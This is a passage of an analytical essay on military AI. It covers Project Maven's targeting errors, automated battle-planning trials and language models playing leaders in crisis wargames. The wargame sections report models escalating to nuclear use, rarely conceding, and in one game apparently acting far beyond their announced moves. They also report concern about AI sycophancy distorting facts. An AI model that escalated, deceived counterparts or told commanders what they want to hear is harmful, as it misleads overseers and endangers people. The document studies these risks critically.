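The American military made a similar mistake long before Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Just Security cites the strike as an example of relying on old data, reportedly an outdated map.

George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, gave a fuller account to a congressional committee that July. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. An officer knew its street address but not its coordinates, and estimated them from the numbering of nearby streets. The estimate gave the location of the embassy instead. Military and intelligence databases should then have shown that an embassy stood there, but it had moved in 1996 and nobody had entered the new location, although American diplomats had visited the building. One intelligence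 officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

In Belgrade, the planners chose a suitable target but got its location wrong, while in Minab they located their target correctly but were mistaken about what was there. In both cases, some Americans knew the truth but the databases did not contain it, and one person had recorded or voiced a doubt that never reached anyone who acted on it.

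The Belgrade case also weakens the idea that a slower process alone would have saved the school. The embassy strike was the only one the CIA proposed during the war, so the agency was not rushing through a list of hundreds. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) adds two later American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them.

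Maven did change the number of targets, and possibly the quality of the checks. As an illustration with invented figures, let one entry in 500 be a civilian building with a military label, and let reviewers catch four in five of these. At 100 targets a day, the expected number of mistaken strikes is

100 × 1/500 × 1/5 = 0.04

or one every 25 days. At 1,000 targets a day, it is one every two and a half days. If the faster pace also means that reviewers catch only half of the wrong entries, it is one a day. Most of this increase comes from volume, even though the database is no worse than before.

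Striking the 1,000 buildings in one day instead of ten gives reviewers nine fewer days to find mistakes. Some of those mistakes would happen at either pace, since the same buildings would have been on the list anyway. But in a slower campaign, reviewers can recheck the remaining targets for the same fault after the first mistake, which they can't do if all the missiles are launched on the first day. The list was also growing. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that hundreds of new locations went onto potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

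Just Security suggests that Maven may also have given an old error a "false aura of analytical confidence". A recommendation on a modern screen may well look more trustworthy than the same entry in a 1980s database, but the CIA's coordinates seem to have carried plenty of authority in 1999.

### The first strikes with Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case, so Shabibi examined Maven's early use in Somalia to see whether the software had affected civilian harm more widely. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* had revealed that it reached an airbase there in December 2017. Working with The Intercept, an American news site, Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, from which readers can calculate the deaths per strike.

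| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 came from a higher average death toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that hurt civilians is weak evidence by itself, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and chance could explain the difference.

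The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare them with the others.

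Shabibi is right to conclude, more narrowly, that there is no evidence here that Maven reduced harm, as its supporters had said AI would. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. To support that claim, the Pentagon could release a list of the strikes that used Maven so researchers could compare them with strikes made without it under the same rules.

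Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

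If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. Early versions were often bad even at detection. Manson reports accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Current models are probably better, but a better detector would not have saved the school, because the school was on a list and nobody needed to detect it.

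### Using AI to recheck the records

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a September Bloomberg report, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to the targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

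This is a good use for AI. The building was not moving, the evidence was public, and there were years to find it. Software can compare old and new images of every site on the list and search for a school's website in Persian, checking the last site as thoroughly as the first. A false alarm takes up perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time, whereas a false alarm in an air-defence battery can kill a pilot.

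In another invented example, a target list has 10,000 entries, and 50 of the buildings have become civilian. The software flags 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, so analysts get about 540 flags, of which 45 are real errors. At half an hour each, checking the flags would take about 270 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole list.

The software still misses five buildings. These are likely to be difficult cases, such as a clinic with no sign or playground, and they now look safer to strike because a computer has checked them. Reviewers need to treat the absence of a flag as only weak evidence that a building is safe to strike, and keep doing their own checks.

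The check should also be independent of the record. A language model that reads a file labelled "naval base" may describe a school yard as a parade ground, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* interpreted new reports to fit their belief that the aircraft was an F-14. It would be better to show the model only recent images and public information, ask it what the building is, and then compare its answer with the label.

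An enemy can exploit these checks by painting a playground beside a barracks or inventing a school's website, so a flag shouldn't remove a target permanently. It could safely suspend the target until an analyst has reviewed it. A mistaken flag would usually only delay a strike on a building that will still be there later. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Letting it suspend them would automate only the decision to delay a strike.

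Much of the protection doesn't require AI. A rule could block any target whose most recent confirmed image is more than, for example, 90 days old. It would sometimes delay a legitimate strike, but computers can compare dates reliably, and the rule would have blocked a target with a seven-year-old image. The analyst who confirms the new image would also have to record what the building is now used for, because a recent image is little help if the analyst only checks that the building is still standing.

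Maven's most serious remaining fault is that it cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst agrees, someone still has to change the original entry. Otherwise the correction may end up like the 2019 note, and another headquarters could put the same building on a new target list.

All this requires people, and the military has neglected targeting as a career. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the field had declined over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find anyone to fill the posts.

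## Drawing up plans of attack

Once a commander has approved a target, the staff have to work out how to attack it, including which aircraft or troops to send, when, and by what route. The US Air Force has been testing software that does this work in seconds. In one test, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best program's plans sound, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

### How a staff builds a plan

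*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps. The staff first analyse the mission, working out what the order requires and what resources they have. They then develop several courses of action, such as the dawn assault and the night crossing in the earlier bridge example. Next they wargame each one, playing out the moves of both sides. Finally, the commander chooses one.

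All of this depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues warn that plans based on a wrong forecast may fail. If the brigade expects the enemy to defend the bridge but the enemy is waiting upstream, the night crossing will go badly however well the staff timed the boats.

Planning software works in a similar order. Someone first encodes the units, their positions and strengths, and the limits on what they may do. The program then generates options, simulates or scores each one, and ranks them. It can adapt an old plan, as case-based planning does, or build a new one.

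### Placing platoons on a Swedish peninsula

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the second kind, built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. In the scenario, an enemy battalion of 16 platoons advances across Rådmansö, a peninsula in central Sweden, and the program decides where to put the defending platoons. The map has 14 areas, called boxes, where fighting could happen. With 16 defending platoons there are 14<sup>16</sup> possible placements, or about two billion billion, so the program can't try them all.

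The program starts with 256 very different placements and simulates the battle for each. It then makes new ones from the better placements by moving one platoon to another box or by combining two placements, taking each platoon's position from one or the other. It simulates each new placement, adds it to the list and drops the worst placement. With ten platoons, the program needs to simulate only about 4,500 placements, which takes under eight minutes on average.

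In the simulation, platoons fight when they meet in a box. The program looks up each side's losses in a US Army table, according to their relative strength and how well prepared they are. At the end it scores the placement:

score = 1.1 × enemy strength that breaks through − 0.2 × own strength left

Strength is measured in battalions, and a lower score is better. The program found that seven platoons were enough to stop the enemy. Its best placement, which an officer would recognise as a sensible defence, put one platoon forward to delay the advance and five farther back, where they won the deciding fight.

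Many of the best placements are nearly identical, so the program groups similar ones and shows the best of each group. Schubert and colleagues worried that an officer who saw only the top plan could only accept or reject it, and might end up ignoring the system.

The simulated battle leaves out terrain and weather, and the enemy platoons keep to fixed routes however the fighting goes. The top plan is therefore the best one against an enemy who doesn't react. The loss table also has some odd entries. When both sides are fully prepared, an attacker facing twice its own strength loses 65 per cent, but one facing three times its strength loses only 30 per cent. A program that searches thousands of placements could exploit a quirk like this by holding back a platoon that any officer would send.

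### Choosing what the score rewards

The numbers in the formula matter as much as the search. Suppose one plan stops the whole enemy force but leaves the defenders with a strength of only 0.10, while another lets 0.05 through and leaves them with 0.30. The first scores −0.02 and the second −0.005, and lower scores are better, so the program ranks the first higher. But the first plan loses about three more of the defenders' platoons to stop roughly one more enemy platoon. A commander who needs the battalion again tomorrow might well choose the second.

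The same problem arises with learned models. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army project to generate plans for small units by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward. In the test case, a squad of about ten soldiers attacks a similar enemy squad in a mock village. The software gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad is destroyed. It also gains 0.45 for each enemy death and loses 0.50 for each friendly death.

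Under those rules, a squad that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own soldiers scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5 points. A squad that stays out of the fight and loses nobody scores about zero. The software would learn to accept nine deaths for a win, which may be right if the village is vital but is otherwise appalling. As in Tatarchenko's procedure, a commander should set these values for each mission instead of using ones a programmer chose.

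Corbett is still developing the system. It has to run on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and produce a plan within six hours, because a small unit has roughly that long to plan. The simulator can already move a squad along a route its leader has drawn, but it can't yet send two soldiers ahead to look, as a real squad often would.

### The three DASH experiments of 2025

The best public evidence on how such software compares with people comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In each trial, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports that planners have divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them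 in battle management. Each 2025 trial tested one of the 13.

DASH-1, an Air Force experiment in April 2025, tested software that helps crews decide what to do about something on the map, such as striking an enemy unit or refuelling a friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that crews with the software decided seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the software made errors about as often as people did. But the crews had already worked through a similar scenario without the software, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

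The task in DASH-2, held in July, was to choose the best weapon for a target. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 400 times faster per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the trials, said that some of the software's plans would not have worked.

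The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more upbeat and put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true, because people's plans contain mistakes too. Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than anyone could read.

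In the DASH-3 experiment in September, people and software drew up complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

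Part of the software's advantage was exact recall. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* explains that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers and their chances of defeating particular targets. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered the figures, whereas "the computer does not forget," said Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials.

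### Combining the tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three steps in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for carrying them out, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

One captain said that a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that they could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had another week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the Air Force was still analysing the data, and Ohlund did not say what percentage of the plans were sound.

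That percentage would be especially useful for a chain of tools, because each tool builds on the previous one's output. If each of three tools were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 91 per cent of the time.

Another DASH followed in July. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley says the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running and set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. This was probably the hardest round so far, but the release gives no figures for how many plans were sound.

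The 400-fold speed gain in DASH-2 compares software working alone with people working alone. When crews used the tools, the reported gains were about sevenfold in DASH-1 and five- or sixfold in MASH. These smaller figures are a better guide to how much faster a headquarters would work, since people still have to read the plans and choose one.

### Infrared weapons and cloud

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave one example of an unworkable plan. The software might pick an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. Even with the right aircraft, warhead and route, such a plan fails because the weapon can't detect the target through the clouds.

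The software's design was brittle because the developers had left out a factor, so it would make the same mistake whenever that factor mattered. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part, said the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise particular messages. He thought the Air Force could help by organising its data better.

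Developers fixed many problems during the rounds. In DASH-2 they often sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute practice runs and changed their code in response to complaints. Henley says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators' main job in MASH was to find faults in the tools' reasoning, and that the number and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week.

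By DASH-3, at least one company had also prepared its data much more thoroughly. Ohlund said that the developers of the tool that scored 97 per cent had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. So that score was partly due to people's work on the briefing before timing began.

It is less clear whether anyone had solved the cloud problem. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the trials, said weather was perhaps "difficult to code against". Planning around a closed airfield is also a different task from checking whether a missile can see through cloud. The rise from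 DASH-2's faulty plans to 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the software had learned to handle weather, especially as the two rounds set different tasks.

### How far to trust the 97 per cent

The Air Force ran the trial, judged the plans and announced the results, and it wants to buy software of this kind. The figures could still be right. Ohlund was open about their limits, and General Claude volunteered the failures in DASH-2. But neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the percentages cover, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

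A bigger problem is that 97 per cent is the score of the best of seven tools, while 48 per cent is the score for people in general. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with an 85 per cent chance of getting any plan right, and each produced 30 plans. The luckiest would typically get about 28 right, or 93 per cent, so it would look about eight points better than it was. An army buying the winning tool should expect it to do somewhat worse next time. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

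The people were also at a disadvantage. Most had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had an hour, were deliberately put under stress, and worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. They would probably have done much better than 48 per cent if they had been planning a routine airstrike.

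Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Crews in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that some plans still needed work. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

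### Surprises for the software

The software was better prepared for DASH-3 than the people were, because the developers knew what kind of plan their tools had to produce and the winning team had worked through the briefing in advance. In DASH-1, the scenario that crews ran with the tools was similar to the one before it. In DASH-2, the developers watched crews at work before designing anything.

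Some events may have come closer to a real surprise, such as the drifting ship and an unexplained electromagnetic signal that crews had to investigate. The rule changes of July 2026 are the most promising case, because software that had stored the old rules would have had to discard them. But the Air Force hasn't published separate results for any of these events or said how much the developers knew beforehand, so the public record contains no clear test of the tools on a situation they weren't built for.

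Planning tools might pass such a test. The leading models became far better at unfamiliar games during 2026, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, and planning tools built on them may have improved too. The Air Force could find out by keeping one kind of event secret from the developers and reporting the results for it separately. For example, it could give the wrong range for one missile in the briefing and then let an early strike fall short. A good crew would begin to doubt the briefing's figures, but a tool whose main strength is remembering those figures perfectly might keep planning with the wrong range.

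### Checking a batch of ten

Even if 97 per cent of plans are sound, a commander who receives many at once will often receive a bad one. If errors are independent, about 26 per cent of ten-plan batches will contain at least one bad plan (1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.26).

The risk of using a flawed plan depends on how the commander chooses. Someone who picked at random would get a flawed plan only 3 per cent of the time. But a flaw can make a plan look better. A plan that doesn't account for cloud can use the nearest aircraft, and one that leaves out a necessary tanker needs fewer aircraft. If a flaw always put a plan at the top of the ranking, the commander would get a flawed one 26 per cent of the time. The real risk is between those two figures.

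The errors are probably not independent either. In DASH-2, a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so at least two-thirds of its bad recommendations had the same cause. In the extreme case, where every plan in a batch shares the same flaw or none does, only 3 per cent of batches contain a bad plan, but all ten plans in those batches are bad. Comparing the plans wouldn't reveal the flaw, because they would all share it.

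If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, about as long as people in DASH-3 took to write their own. Checking all 6,000 solutions from one of the DASH-2 tools would take 200 hours. It makes more sense to check only the plan the commander intends to use. Including a minute for the software, that takes about three minutes, which is still six times faster than people working alone. If the officer catches four out of five bad plans, the risk of using one falls to about 0.6 per cent when the plan is picked at random, or about 5 per cent when flawed plans rank highest.

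Catching four in five mistakes may be optimistic. The mistakes in DASH-2 were subtle, and the tools are most useful for suggesting ships, satellites or jammers that an air crew wouldn't have thought of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He would also struggle to spot a mistake in a plan that used them. Someone who knows the system has to check a plan like that, and waiting for that person could use up much of the time saved.

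Software can do part of the checking. Once developers know about the cloud problem, a separate rule can reject any plan that relies on an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, and it can screen thousands of plans in seconds. It is fairly safe to let the rule discard plans without human review, because if it wrongly discards one, there are usually plenty of others. But the rule can't catch a mistake that nobody has thought of yet, so a person should still check and choose any plan that ends in a strike. Some of the other DASH tasks can be automated further, such as finding new bases for aircraft whose own base has been damaged, because a controller can redirect an aircraft while it still has fuel.

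## Machines playing the commander in wargames

The planning tools in the Air Force trials worked from a 20-page briefing, and judges could tell whether each plan was sound. Briefing a machine and marking its answers are much harder when the question is whether to escalate a crisis, what the other side's leaders intend, or when to stop fighting, because every crisis has its own leaders and history.

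Machines could still influence these decisions. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, “war”?* that leaders might ask an AI system for advice on whether to go to war, or that automatic defences might start one without human approval. For example, two navies' uncrewed submarines could react to each other until one of them fired. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to find out how the models would handle such decisions.

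### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a language model play eight countries at once over 14 simulated days. Each day, each country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2, and a raw version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. They ran ten games with each model from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

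All five models escalated early on, even when the game began in peace, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions, which is an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game because the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions, including messages. The raw GPT-4 once explained an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it," and averaged about 20 per game.

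*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats had confronted a US aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the second of the game's two moves, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts in the same crisis.

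Of the game's 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like people on this measure. The models also failed in ways that would matter in a real command. In some games, the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", none of the models' choices changed significantly, which suggests they would be a poor guide to what a particular enemy leader might do.

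### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

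Payne gave each option a hidden number, and whichever side chose the more extreme option gained territory. A side won outright if its lead was big enough. Otherwise, the side that was ahead won after 40 turns or, in 12 of the games, at a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. Once a side reached the nuclear options, each move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident.

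Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21). This figure appears to count every move at or above a limited nuclear strike on the scale. Two of the options above that level are threats against cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

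| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and the other two were accidents that followed extreme choices by GPT-5.2. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 left less room for error than a careful commander would have. It had issued a final warning, which was only one step below all-out war, so any accident would have started one.

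The models also rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

The games differed too much to show whether language models became more warlike between 2024 and 2026. Rivera and colleagues started some of theirs in peace, while Payne started all of his in a crisis. The change in skill is clearer. The 2024 models could not tell a pacifist from a sociopath, but Payne's models tracked each opponent's behavior and exploited it.

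### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules help to explain why the models used nuclear weapons so often. If one side ordered an all-out conventional attack and the other a limited nuclear strike, the second side gained territory. Both sides lost troops and weapons, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score. The game treated a nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out attack on the same turn. Threats against cities also moved less territory until either side had used a nuclear weapon, which was another reason to use one. The models weren't given the numbers behind these rules, but they had access to the change in territory after each turn.

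The instructions also gave the models good reason to avoid concessions, whatever their general tendencies. In one scenario, they told each leader that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they warned that backing down would make allies defect.

The deadlines also mattered, especially for GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, its escalation in a game typically peaked at deploying nuclear weapons near the front. With one, the typical peak rose to a level between threatening cities and a final warning. In one of the deadline scenarios, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything. A side that was slightly behind on turn 14 had nothing to lose, so a nuclear strike was a sensible gamble within the game. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the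 whole change.

The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. It is better evidence that they will use such weapons when the instructions describe defeat as unbearable and the rules reward escalation. That is still worrying, because real governments often describe defeat as unbearable.

### Changing the instructions

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got very different results from a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. Their AI players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and at first they also set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear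 weapons only when Red had an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that the objective causes the escalation, rather than anything in the model's character. Two other analysts, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame training data that contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson say they can't tell which explanation is right because they have only a few runs of each version. Both could be right, since an objective might lead a model to draw on the writing about coercion in its training data.

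The version with an objective is the most relevant to military use, because a commander always has a mission. The brigade in the earlier example had to get a column across a river by Thursday. Its commander should also notice if taking the bridge was about to start a much larger war, and ask headquarters whether the crossing was still worth it. A machine too rigid to do this could start that war by pursuing the crossing.

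Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, are more optimistic. They reran part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B, and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions of about 1,800 words, telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear attacks stopped. Making the model's output less random, without changing the instructions, reduced the score by 48 per cent.

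Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their result does show that a careful user can make a model much less aggressive. But if 50 words can halve the escalation, other wording might double it, and a tired staff officer may not know which effect his or her wording will have. Their game also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

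### Predicting what an opponent will do

The best evidence for the models is how well they dealt with opponents in Payne's game. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust, but at the nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 accurately described Claude as an opponent that would "jump rungs when it suits them". Gemini cultivated a reputation for being unpredictable.

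A commander facing a language model would care more about whether its predictions came true than about what happens inside it, where Erskine and Miller may be right that it only imitates deliberation and judgment. Claude's forecasts were close to the opponent's move about two-thirds of the time, but in about 6 per cent of turns the opponent moved far more aggressively than Claude had predicted. If those errors were independent, Claude would have about a 50 per cent chance of making at least one in a 12-turn crisis (1 − 0.94<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.52). GPT-5.2 made such errors in 11 per cent of turns, so its chance would be about 75 per cent.

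One game shows how such an error happens. GPT-5.2 was playing Gemini with a deadline on turn 20, and for 18 turns it was restrained and often did less than it had threatened. Gemini used this pattern to predict a conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini had matched the new situation to the old ones correctly, but the approaching deadline had changed what its opponent would do. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the deception or changed its behaviour when time ran short.

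People make this mistake too, and a competent enemy will try to cause it. More data about past behaviour helps only until the enemy changes its behaviour. A commander can prepare for that by considering what the enemy could do as well as what it usually does, and by keeping enough in reserve to survive the worst of those possibilities.

### China's AI commander and its limited memory

In 2024 Chinese researchers reported that they had built an "AI commander" to hold supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the Chinese military. According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, a team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing developed it at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. It has no authority outside the laboratory, because Chinese law and doctrine reserve command of the real forces for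 the Communist Party's Central Military Commission.

The team modelled the system on human commanders, including their personalities and weaknesses. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that the team limited how much knowledge the system can use to make decisions. When its memory is full, the system deletes some of that knowledge.

The simplest reason to make an artificial general forget things is realism. Exact recall is one of a computer's main strengths, but it would mislead officers who want to learn how a human general might respond to their plan.

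Forgetting can also help a commander adapt. Suppose an enemy garrison retreated 18 of the first 20 times artillery fired on it, then got a new commander and held its ground the next five times. A machine that weights every attack equally would put the chance of another retreat at 18 in 25, or 72 per cent. One that uses only the last five attacks would put it at zero, which is probably much closer to the truth.

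A short memory also loses rare events that are worth remembering for years, such as the garrison faking a retreat to lure its attackers into a minefield. Payne's game gave each model its opponent's last five turns, plus a separate list of major deceptions that faded by about 15 per cent a turn. A real headquarters can do even better by keeping every record with its date and giving more weight to recent ones, so that officers can still look up the old ones.

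### What Chinese military writers reserve for people

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than eight years of articles in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission. The newspaper's writers accept that AI can process information and draft and screen options, but they insist that a human commander must make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

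The number of articles that explicitly said this rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number that mentioned AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the message became only a little more common relative to coverage of AI. Lim counted keywords, and the newspaper prints only what the authorities approve, so the figures reflect the official position rather than officers' private views.

The main argument is that only a person can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Even an AI system that judged crises better than any general could not be court-martialled for a reckless attack. Because this argument doesn't depend on how well the machine decides, it can't show that a human commander would decide better.

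Lim thinks China's leaders may be tempted to rely on AI anyway. Xi Jinping has purged so many senior officers that only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission are still filled, one of them by Xi. Some American analysts believe that AI is partly meant to make up for an inexperienced officer corps. Lim objects that frightened officers send their superiors false reports. If a division commander claims that 90 per cent of the tanks work when only 60 per cent do, the computer will plan an offensive using the false figure. Systems that rely on radar or satellite images are much less exposed to this problem.

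The *PLA Daily* has also warned about the opposite problem, in which the machine gives commanders the answers they want to hear. The newspaper called AI models' altering of facts to suit their users' biases a "severe threat", according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Similarly, the simulated advisers in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues hardly ever disagreed with each other, even when instructed to, so they would be of little use to a general who was about to make a mistake.

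### An AI staff at the US Army War College

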